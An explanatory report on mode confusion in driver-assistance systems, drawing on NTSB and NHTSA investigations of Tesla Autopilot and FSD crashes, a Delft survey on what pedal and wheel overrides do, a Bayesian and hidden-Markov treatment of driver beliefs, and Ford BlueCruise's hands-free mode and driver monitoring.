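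| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | More than 560 feet (171 m) | Followed another car by about 83 feet (25 m) at 64 to 66 mph (103 to 106 km/h) |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet (171 m) | Began steering left, towards the gore |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet (114 m) | Was inside the gore, no longer detected a car ahead, and began accelerating from 62 mph (100 km/h) |
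| 0 | 0 | Hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph (114 km/h) |

The car accelerated under the same rule that makes an ACC car speed up on an exit ramp. Huang had set a cruising speed of 75 mph (121 km/h), and the car ahead had stayed in the proper lane. The collision warning gave no alert and the emergency brakes did not engage, because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles rather than barriers.

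The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. Tesla's engineers thought it had probably lost track of the lane for a moment or detected a stronger line on the far side of the gore. The sun was low and only six degrees to the left of the camera's line of sight. Investigators who drove the route a few days later found the glare minor and could see the lines, but they could not determine how the glare had affected the camera.

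Huang neither braked nor steered, though an attentive driver would have had time to do either. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop. When the car was in the gore, 114 metres from the barrier, he still had about two seconds to start braking.

The driver had a strategy game open on his phone. During the last 11.5 minutes of the drive, the phone's data use averaged 204 kilobytes a minute, which fits online play, though the records do not show whether he was holding the phone. Autopilot detected no steering force from him for about a third of the time it was active on that trip. It gave him two visual warnings, one of which was followed by an audible warning. But on that kind of road, Autopilot gave its first warning only after three minutes without steering force, so the warning could not help with a fault that took six seconds.

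NTSB's finding of probable cause was that Autopilot steered into the gore because of its limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. NTSB listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. Another driver had crushed the crash cushion 11 days earlier, and NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired it in time.

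### What Huang knew about the fault

The car had steered towards this place before. ABC7 News' *Tesla's Autopilot feature questioned in deadly South Bay crash, NTSB report says* reports that Huang's family had already raised this with reporters, and that documents released by the NTSB confirmed some of their concerns. Investigators examined 15 days of data from his morning commutes and found two similar events. The data contained no satellite positions, so they inferred the location from his usual route and timing.

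| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Autopilot steers left near the gore, and Huang corrects it within two seconds |
| 6–12 March | The car is in for service, and on the last day it gets new software |
| 14 March | Tesla releases another version, with changes to how the car processes camera images |
| 19 March | Autopilot steers left near the gore again, and Huang corrects it within two seconds |
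| 14–23 March | Tesla tries 13 times to send the newer version, but the connection fails each time |
| 23 March | Autopilot steers left into the gore, and Huang does not correct it |

On 19 March, Huang wrote to a friend in Chinese that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" (NTSB's translation).

He may have known about the fault and been distracted when it returned. The message is strong evidence that he knew, because he wrote it only four days before he died and the word "again" shows that he regarded the fault as recurring. Phone logs show that he had the game open at some point on each morning commute that week, including 19 March, but his hands were on the wheel that day when the car turned towards the gore. He may have usually played on the easier stretches and watched the road at this one, but did not look up in time on Friday.

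Alternatively, the driver may have come to believe the fault was gone. The software he received on 12 March could have encouraged this belief only until the 19th, when the car did the same thing again. The version Tesla released on 14 March never reached his car. The remaining possible basis for the belief is his commutes on 20, 21 and 22 March, for which the NTSB mentions no similar event.

Three quiet trips are weak evidence that an occasional fault has disappeared. If it showed up on two of 15 mornings, the chance of three clear trips in a row with the fault still present is (13/15)<sup>3</sup>, or about 65 per cent. Someone who was undecided on Monday evening, giving even odds that the fault was gone, should have raised that to only

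0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65) ≈ 61 per cent

by Thursday evening. Reaching 95 per cent would take 21 clear trips, or about four working weeks. Tesla was updating its software every six to eight weeks at the time, so a commuter who tested each version this way would spend half or more of its life finding out whether it was safe at one junction. These numbers assume that the fault occurred at random and that Autopilot was on each time. People also do not reason like this on their way to work, and a few uneventful trips may reassure them more than they should.

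According to press reports, the family's attorney said Huang had discussed a software patch that affected the steering at this place. This would matter here if confirmed, but NTSB's account of its interviews with his family and a friend about the car's behaviour mentions no such conversation. The claim also leaves unclear what Huang expected. He had a reason to watch the car more closely if he thought a patch had caused the steering problem, but a reason to relax if he thought a patch had fixed it.

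The evidence favours the first reading. Huang probably knew what Autopilot might do at that junction but did not use that knowledge in time, like the airline pilots who could describe the active modes only in the debriefing. The crash is therefore a poor example of an update leaving a driver's knowledge out of date. Overreliance need not involve a false belief either, because a driver can know that a fault exists and still behave for a few seconds as though it did not.

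Updates made it harder for Huang to know what to expect from the car. The version installed on 12 March did not fix the steering problem, and a driver had no practical way to find out whether the next one would. When NTSB asked about painting stripes inside the gore, Tesla answered that they would have made no difference with the software in Huang's car but might have helped newer versions tell the gore from a lane. A driver cannot tell by looking at the road which markings affect the current version.

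In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate warning for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the car detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB did not know whether this or the other software changes would have prevented the crash.

### When the cameras cannot see

A driver can learn to expect a fault at one junction, but glare, fog or dust can impair a car's cameras in many places. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects this and warns the driver in time. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

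In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from a combination of cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also released a software update with a system meant to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, this system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In several of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

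For the driver, impaired cameras are in effect a hidden mode, in which the controls are the same but the car can do less. The car cannot display a change it does not detect. Drivers who see fog cannot tell how much of it the cameras can handle, and sunlight that only annoys a person may blind a camera. In its letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that it was up to them to act.

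Nine crashes are few among 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA has not yet established how often such crashes happen per mile driven with FSD. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

Tesla has so far replied that it has improved the software. It began work on a better detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In the document that closed the first stage of the investigation, NHTSA also mentions Tesla's public claim in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA upgraded the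 investigation, it did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it, and ordinary owners are unlikely to have known more.

### Changes to the warning itself

An update can also change the signals that drivers have learned to rely on. In 2024, according to NHTSA, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who had learned to listen for the chime would take silence to mean that the cameras were fine. Fewer alarms can be an improvement if most of them were false. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the changes and requested any tests of their effect on drivers.

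Tesla also appears to train the detection system on examples, since NHTSA asked for the size of its training data and the thresholds it uses. Such a detector gives each situation a score, and the car warns the driver when the score passes a threshold. The invented example below shows what can happen if engineers raise the threshold. It covers 10,000 situations, and the cameras are impaired in 100 of them.

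| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 90 | 60 |
| False warnings | 300 | 40 |
| Impaired cameras without a warning | 10 | 40 |

Drivers would notice that false warnings had fallen from 300 to 40, and might well conclude that the cameras had improved. They would be much less likely to notice the fourfold increase in real problems that went without a warning, since most of those would not end in a crash. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but drivers cannot tell from release notes about fewer false warnings whether missed problems have fallen too or have increased. NHTSA has asked about this trade-off for every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections or unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

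The agency is also asking whether Tesla's public statements imply more ability than the system has. Its letter lists posts on X in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such posts may become cautious only after meeting a problem, as in Beggiato's experiment, and they may crash the first time the cameras are blinded.

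Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but no reply seems to be public. NHTSA has not announced a recall or closed the case. Tesla did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the upgrade in March, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA has also asked for Tesla's assessment of how well owners understand what FSD can do in poor visibility. If Tesla has measured this before and after updates, its answer could provide evidence that the Volvo study could not, from drivers who used both the old and new versions.

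## Who controls the speed after a pedal press: a survey and two crashes

Drivers can lose track of what a car is doing even when its software has not changed, because pressing a pedal or turning the wheel changes the car's mode. Degani lost track of a cruise control that only controlled speed. Partial automation also steers, and an override can suspend one function while the other keeps running. The driver then has to know which function is still on.

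### One press, two functions

Suppose a car with partial automation is following a lorry on a motorway when the driver presses the accelerator. Typically, while the pedal is down, the driver controls the speed and the car keeps steering but does not brake for the lorry. When the driver releases the pedal, the car usually resumes automatic speed control. Pressing the brake cancels speed control until the driver switches it on again, and in some cars it also switches off automatic steering. Turning the wheel can switch off automatic steering but leave speed control running.

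These rules vary by brand, so a driver who learned them in one car can be wrong about them in another. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared owner's manuals from nine brands, including Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Toyota and Volvo. Braking switched off ACC in all nine cars but lane keeping in only five. Turning the wheel switched off lane keeping in five and ACC in none. Pressing the accelerator switched off ACC in about half, and in some of those only after a long press.

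### What 838 people expected

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology, also surveyed 838 licensed drivers online between December 2022 and February 2023. Most respondents were from the United States and the United Kingdom. For each action, they said whether they thought the driver or the car would then mainly control the speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the steering. The table gives the share who chose the driver. Mohammad and colleagues later re-analysed this survey.

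| Driver's action | Function | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | Speed | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| | Distance | 84.8% | 74.1% |
| | Steering | 76.9% | 51.9% |
| Turns the wheel | Speed | 46.1% | 43.4% |
| | Distance | 47.1% | 43.4% |
| | Steering | 93.9% | 85.4% |
| Presses the accelerator | Speed | 86.4% | 82.3% |
| | Distance | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| | Steering | 44.4% | 40.8% |

The researchers did not mark the answers right or wrong, because the right answer often depends on the car. But some answers were wrong for all nine cars whose manuals they checked. At Level 2, 46 to 47 per cent wrongly thought that turning the wheel would give them control of speed and distance. After braking, 13 per cent wrongly thought the car would still control the speed, and 15 per cent wrongly thought it would still control the distance.

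A driver who swerves round a pothole and wrongly believes this has switched everything off may be startled when the road clears and the car accelerates, much as Degani was on his exit ramp. The opposite mistake is to think the car will still keep its distance after the driver presses the accelerator, as 27 per cent did. A driver who believes this may keep a foot on the pedal and wait too long for the car to brake.

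That 27 per cent may include correct answers, however, because the question described pressing the pedal "to speed up above a set speed" without specifying whether the foot was still down. In a car that resumes speed control when the driver lifts the foot, either answer can be correct, depending on whether the driver has lifted it yet.

The survey's introduction also told people that certain actions can lead to the automation "being turned off", which probably nudged them towards answering that the driver was in charge. Without that hint, even more of them might have thought that the car would keep steering or keep its distance after the driver pressed the accelerator. Only 229 of the 838 respondents had used both ACC and lane keeping, so the answers reflect what people expect of such cars more than what experienced users know. "I don't know" made up less than 3 per cent of answers. Kim and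 colleagues take this as a sign of confidence, but people filling in an online survey may have guessed.

Respondents expected the car to keep doing more of the driving at Level 3 than at Level 2. The share who thought the driver would be in charge fell by nearly eight percentage points on average, and by 25 points for steering after braking. At Level 2, more than 99 per cent would keep their hands on the wheel after any of these actions, but at Level 3, 34 per cent would leave them off after braking and 23 per cent after turning the wheel. In a car that offers both levels, drivers may therefore expect different results from the same pedal press, depending on which level they think is active.

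### Katy, Texas, June 2026

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, who had been delivering food, told police that self-driving was on. According to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026), Elon Musk replied on social media that this account "makes no sense" because FSD drives slowly through residential streets.

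The NTSB published its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), on 15 July. The driver had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit.

The driver's statement and the NTSB's finding can both be true. FSD may have been on and still steering while the driver controlled the speed. According to the headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026), an Associated Press article, investigators found that a human was steering. The preliminary report covers the pedal and the speed but contains no finding about who or what was steering.

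Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. Their complaint gives more detail, which Covering Katy's *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* sets out. These are allegations that no court had tested by then:

1. With FSD on, the driver pressed the accelerator while approaching a stop sign, and the car continued through the junction.
2. On the street where the crash happened, FSD signalled left and began to turn towards the next delivery.
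3. The driver gradually pressed the accelerator harder. The steering wheel straightened and the car carried on towards the houses.
4. He held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds, and the car reached about 73 mph (117 km/h). He did not brake at all in the last minute.

The investigator who wrote the complaint says that pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed but leaves FSD in control of the steering and the destination. That makes the third step hard to explain. FSD may have abandoned the turn because the car was going too fast, or the driver may have turned the wheel himself. Which of these happened affects how much of the crash the pedal press alone explains.

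Several explanations fit at least some of the evidence:

- **Mode confusion.** The driver may have wanted to go faster and assumed that the car would still make the turn or brake for the end of the road. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid", which suggest a reason for pressing the pedal. But it is hard to see why he would have kept it on the floor for six seconds as the houses approached.
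- **Pedal error.** A driver who means to brake but has a foot on the accelerator tends to press harder when the car fails to slow. This would explain the full throttle and the absence of braking, though the gradual increase fits less well.
- **Loss of awareness.** He told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". Hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, which does not rule out that he fell asleep.
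- **Recklessness.** The prosecutors allege that he knowingly overrode FSD and sped. This requires no false belief about the mode.

In a lawsuit against Tesla and the driver, Avila's family alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated unintentionally, as FOX 26 Houston's *Katy tesla crash* (2026) reports. According to the complaint, inspectors found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or interference from the floor mat.

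The car recorded how far the pedal moved, but not what the driver expected to happen. His statement that self-driving was on is also weak evidence, because he made it after a fatal crash and it does not show whether he expected the car to brake. A later Covering Katy article noted that the preliminary report leaves the cause of the crash open, and the pedal data does not settle whether it was mode confusion, pedal error or something else.

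### Key Largo and *Benavides v. Tesla*

An older crash raises the same question about the accelerator, and the account of what the driver was doing is clearer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026), and struck an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

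Tesla maintains that McGee overrode Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. By Tesla's account, this suspended speed control, so the car would not brake for the junction or the SUV while he kept pressing. McGee has said he trusted the car to brake for an obstacle. If both accounts are right, this is mode confusion in a strict sense, because he expected the car to brake while his foot on the pedal was preventing it from doing so.

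McGee was looking at the floor, so the display at that moment matters less than it would for a driver looking ahead. Even a plain message that the car would not brake could not have helped him unless a sound came with it. An earlier message could have corrected him only if he had read it and connected it with the pedal.

At the trial, Benavides' family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed the driver. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* summarises its position as driver error rather than a design defect. In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility. The damages against the company, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists them, were:

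- $19.5 million to Benavides' estate
- $23.1 million to Angulo
- $200 million in punitive damages

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

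Several business and legal groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The US Chamber of Commerce and its allies object that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

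The Chamber's objection has some force, because in 2019 pressing the accelerator also overrode cruise control in other makers' cars. The best reply is probably that a driver who hears "Autopilot" may expect more of the car than one who hears "cruise control", so the same pedal rule can mislead more people. The verdict does not settle that point, because jurors divided responsibility between the driver and the company and did not have to decide what McGee believed about the mode.

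Both drivers pressed the accelerator. McGee said what he expected the car to do, and his search for the phone explains why he did not brake, but the Katy driver's expectation is unknown. The systems also differ. A driver who overrides FSD's speed gives up more assistance than an Autopilot driver does, because FSD normally handles junctions and Autopilot would not have stopped for the junction anyway.

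### Belief as a probability

*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to represent such mistakes. A Markov model describes something that moves between states, where the probability of each move depends only on the present state. Here the states are the car's modes. They are "hidden" because only the driver's belief about them can be observed, and that belief may be wrong.

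Let *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the probability that a car in mode *i* is in mode *j* at the next step, and *b*<sub>*ik*</sub> the probability that the driver of a car in mode *i* believes it is in mode *k*. The car has to be in some mode next and the driver has to believe something, so for every mode *i*

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = 1 and Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *b*<sub>*ik*</sub> = 1

The driver is right about which mode is active with probability *b*<sub>*ii*</sub>, so the probability of mode confusion is 1 − *b*<sub>*ii*</sub>. The researchers distinguish two kinds of wrong belief. In a miss, the driver thinks the automation is on when it is off, and so does too little. In a false alarm, the driver thinks it is off when it is on, and prepares to act without needing to. McGee's belief, if he held it, was a miss. The survey respondents who thought turning the wheel would give them control of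 the speed were describing a false alarm.

The model also shows why counting the modes in a manual is not enough. In the Tesla Model S that Janssen and colleagues describe, one pull on a lever started ACC and two quick pulls added automatic steering. That makes four combinations of functions, but they count six modes, because a driver can arrive in ACC by three routes:

- One pull on the lever starts ACC, as the driver intended.
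- Two pulls should have started the steering as well, but the car registered only one. The driver believes that the car is steering.
- The driver turned the wheel to end all automation, but the car ended only the steering. The driver believes that everything is off.

The car does the same thing in all three cases, so the driver's belief depends on how the car got there. Sarter and Woods added the question of how it got there to Wiener's three questions. In the second case, the driver may realise the mistake when the car fails to follow a bend, and then pull the lever again.

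No one had measured these probabilities when the paper appeared, so the framework organises data rather than predicting outcomes. It also grows quickly as modes are added. With *N* known modes and one more for anything unforeseen, a full model has up to 2(*N* + 1)² links between modes and from modes to beliefs. Three known modes give up to 32 links, which the researchers cut to 16 by leaving out the unforeseen mode and beliefs they considered unlikely. Deciding what to leave out takes judgement, and a designer could omit a mistake that later causes a death.

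The same idea can describe the problem from the driver's seat, where the mode is hidden and the driver infers it from cues. Janssen and colleagues mention research on this kind of belief updating as a natural fit for their framework. Let *p* be the driver's probability that the car will still brake. A cue appears with probability *u* if the car will brake and *w* if it will not. By Bayes' rule, a driver who has seen the cue should now believe

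*p*<sub>new</sub> = *p* · *u* / [*p* · *u* + (1 − *p*) · *w*]

Take a driver who is 95 per cent sure that the car will still brake. All the numbers here are invented.

- **An icon** appears in 90 per cent of cases when the car will brake and in 70 per cent when it will not, perhaps because it stays lit as long as the steering works. The new belief is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.035), or about 96 per cent.
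- **A warning** appears in 5 per cent of cases when the car will brake and in 90 per cent when it will not. If the driver sees this warning instead of the icon, the belief falls to 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.045), or about 51 per cent.

The icon is almost useless because it appears nearly as often when the car will not brake as when it will, yet it makes the driver slightly more confident that the car will brake. The warning is 18 times as likely when the car will not brake, but because the driver starts out 95 per cent sure that it will, the warning only lowers that confidence to about 50 per cent. That should still be enough to make anyone brake. A driver who is looking for a phone on the floor sees neither the icon nor the warning and remains 95 per cent sure.

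Knowing how the pedal works changes a driver's expectations faster than any cue. A driver who is 95 per cent sure that the car will brake, but knows that pressing the accelerator always suspends braking, should drop to zero at the moment of pressing. A driver who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that pressing the accelerator suspends braking should still be about 86 per cent sure (0.95 × 0.9) that the car will brake. The formula describes what a careful driver should conclude and does not describe what real drivers conclude.

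The same formula shows how silence can falsely reassure a driver after an update removes a warning, as a Tesla update did with a chime. Before the update, the car is silent in 95 per cent of the cases where it will brake and 10 per cent of those where it will not, so silence should raise the driver's belief that it will brake from 95 to 99.4 per cent. After the update, silence is equally likely in both cases, so the belief should stay at 95 per cent. A driver who does not know about the change would still raise it to 99.4 per cent, and so have about a ninth of the doubt they should have.

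### Measuring mode confusion

To fill in such a model, researchers would need to measure what drivers believe while they drive. van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, review how others have tried. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and carried out the study for the Dutch government, which is considering whether to assess how cars interact with their drivers before it approves new models. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is an engineering standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. An HMI is a human-machine interface, such as a display.)

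| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires after a drive | People misread questions and rate themselves subjectively |
| Reaction times and errors when taking over | Tiredness or inattention can also cause a slow response |
| Eye tracking, heart rate and skin response | The equipment can disturb normal behaviour |
| A second task during the drive | It measures mental load, and mode confusion only indirectly |
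| A combination of knowledge tests, glances and driving data | It takes a long time and is hard to use with many people |

van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method captures mode confusion. They compare it to workload or distraction, which researchers also have to infer from several signs. After a crash, investigators are worse off still. They have pedal and steering records, which belong to the second row of the table, plus whatever the driver remembers or chooses to tell them.

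Drivers can lose track of the automation mode without showing it in their behaviour. The TNO researchers cite an on-road experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which some people driving a Tesla Model S believed that partial automation was on when they had only ACC, or no automation at all. They often discovered the mistake because a researcher in the car asked about it or because the car behaved unexpectedly, rather than from the display. If the researcher had not asked, some of these episodes would not have shown up in the data.

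TNO contributes a method for finding likely confusion before a car goes on sale. An assessor uses the manual to draw a diagram of every mode and the transitions between them. For each message between car and driver, the assessor then checks whether one side sends it and whether the other perceives it and interprets it correctly. A failure at any of these steps becomes a case to test on the road.

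The researchers tried this near Düsseldorf in a BMW 740d with several modes, including a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic. In one test, the traffic ahead sped up seconds after the driver had switched that system on, and the car signalled him to take over. He floored the accelerator, but nothing happened because his hands were touching the wheel without gripping it. Pressing the pedal counts as a takeover only if the driver is also holding the wheel. He believed he was controlling the speed when the car still was, the reverse of McGee's situation.

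The car surprised the driver by following the international regulation for such systems. Regulators presumably wanted to prevent an accidental pedal press from ending the automation. TNO's researchers suggest that the car could have told the driver aloud to grip the wheel, though they do not say the rule is wrong. In the Delft survey, 73 per cent chose putting their hands on the wheel as a way to take over when the car asks, and only 4 per cent chose the accelerator. The BMW driver's reaction would therefore have been easy to miss in a questionnaire. Drivers in the same test campaign who had no urgent need for a pedal took over without trouble.

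The study used one car and a few situations, and did not estimate how often confusion would lead to a crash. van der Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably missed some of the conditions that could cause confusion. The manual left some transitions unclear, so they had to fill in parts of the diagram by driving the car. An assessor would have to recheck the diagram whenever a software update changed a mode, a message or the effect of a pedal.

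## Hands-free and hands-on modes: Ford BlueCruise

BlueCruise, the partial automation system in some Ford cars, has a hands-free mode that works up to 80 mph (129 km/h). If the driver presses the accelerator and exceeds that speed, the car switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. Both modes are Level 2, so the driver must watch the road in either one.

BlueCruise is a useful comparison with the Hyundai and Tesla systems because nobody claims that it learned from its drivers. In the two crashes that federal investigators have examined most closely, the cars still had the software Ford installed at the factory, so if those drivers misunderstood BlueCruise, it was not because the system had changed.

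### What moves the car between modes

The main differences between the modes, as the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes them for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, are:

| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Motorways that Ford has approved, called Blue Zones | Any road with suitable lanes and markings |
| How the car monitors the driver | A camera tracks the driver's gaze | The same camera, plus steering force |
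| Highest cruising speed | 80 mph (129 km/h) | 113 mph (182 km/h) |

Ford says the hands-free mode covers 97 per cent of US and Canadian highways without intersections or traffic signals, according to Shepardson of Reuters. To start either mode, the driver must look ahead and hold the wheel, and the car must be centred between visible lane lines. After that, the mode can change without a command from the driver, for instance when the car leaves a Blue Zone.

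Each mode has its own icon on the instrument panel. If hands-free driving ends while the driver's hands are off the wheel, a visual warning can also appear. This happened twice within about ten minutes on the trip that ended in one of the crashes, and both times the driver had a hand on the wheel within two seconds.

Drivers also need a subscription for the hands-free mode. If it lapses, they lose that mode but can still combine ACC with automatic steering. In the 2022 cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) and Intelligent ACC, which adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, could each be on or off while BlueCruise was running. With the two BlueCruise modes, that makes eight combinations.

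### The limit at 65 mph

Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even if the sensors have detected it. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so BlueCruise can still respond when a car it is following brakes to a halt.

BlueCruise can respond differently to the same stopped car at 60 mph than at 70, which in effect creates another pair of modes. The driver does not choose between them, and the car stays in hands-free mode throughout. Experience can also mislead drivers, since someone who has often seen BlueCruise stop behind slowing traffic may reasonably conclude that it stops for stopped cars.

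Ford chose the limit to avoid false alarms, such as braking for a bridge or a road sign. Suppose the sensors detect 10,000 stationary objects at motorway speed, ten of which are vehicles in the car's lane. If the software recognises 90 per cent of those vehicles and misclassifies 1 per cent of the other objects as vehicles, the car brakes correctly 9 times and wrongly about 100 times. Sudden braking on a motorway can also cause a crash, so the limit is defensible.

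It is harder to defend leaving the 65 mph limit out of the owner's manual, where Ford does warn that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system". The figure is also uncertain, because the Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Ford gave NHTSA a limit of 62 mph (100 km/h).

Ford pointed out that AEB still works above that speed, and the manual gives no maximum speed for detecting vehicles. But Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current AEB systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. A driver who read the whole manual could still overestimate what the car would do.

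### What Ford found before launch

Ford knew from its own research that drivers misunderstood systems of this kind. The Wall Street Journal reviewed unredacted documents that Ford had given NHTSA, including presentations about two studies.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, on a highway in Michigan. Eighty per cent missed the first signal to take back the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings. One in four wrongly believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if the system's steering failed and the car drifted out of its lane.

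In 2019, Ford tested its own unfinished system on Highway 101 in California:

- More than half of the participants did not press the correct button for ACC.
- Sixty per cent wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane after drifting out.
- Ten per cent did not respond to the first warnings when Ford simulated a situation in which they had to take the wheel.

Drivers who believed the car would steer itself back showed mode confusion, because they were wrong about what the active mode could do. Pressing the wrong button is weaker evidence, since a driver can understand a system and still not find the button. Drivers may also miss a light because they weren't paying attention or because the display was unclear. The two studies used different cars on different roads, so the rise from one in four to 60 per cent does not show that Ford's system was more confusing than GM's.

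Ford said it improved the dashboard graphics and warning messages before it launched BlueCruise in 2021. It also said that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the "critical components" after one drive. That fits Beggiato and colleagues' finding that people learn ACC quickly at first. But it is unclear which components Ford counted as critical, and hardly any drivers approach a stationary car at more than 65 mph on a first drive. GM said the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving.

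Ford also said that neither customer feedback nor its research has shown confusion since the launch. But at least one later crash suggests that some drivers may still lose track of which systems are on. Near Toledo, Ohio, a pickup truck sped up on an exit ramp, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The passenger, a Ford engineer, told the company that her husband had tried to switch BlueCruise off but could not. Ford later said the truck's data showed that both BlueCruise and cruise control had been off for at least 20 seconds, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

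If Ford's data are right, the driver may have blamed the automation for something his own foot was doing. That could be mode confusion, a pedal error or both, as in the Katy crash.

The name BlueCruise can be ambiguous. After a fatal crash in Georgia in 2021, the driver's family said he had been using elements of BlueCruise. Ford told NHTSA that his truck lacked the software that made BlueCruise work, but in other documents it called the same kind of equipment "hands-on" BlueCruise.

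### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone, and neither its driver nor the car itself braked or steered away. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

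The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had seen it in time to change lanes. The Mach-E's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. His car recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
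| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for almost five seconds and glance up for 0.2, watching the road for about 4 per cent of the time without ever getting a warning.

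The driver got two warnings for longer looks away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he had his eyes off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, asks for a warning once a driver's glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30, and the count restarts only after the driver looks ahead for two full seconds. Under that rule, the car might well have warned him again.

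The Wall Street Journal reports that Ford told NHTSA the driver had ignored warnings for 30 seconds. The data in the NTSB report do not fit that description well. Both warnings came early in a sequence that escalates to a continuous sound, vibration and finally braking if the driver keeps looking away. He must have looked up after the first warning, or it would have escalated, so the warnings got his eyes back to the road, but not for long enough.

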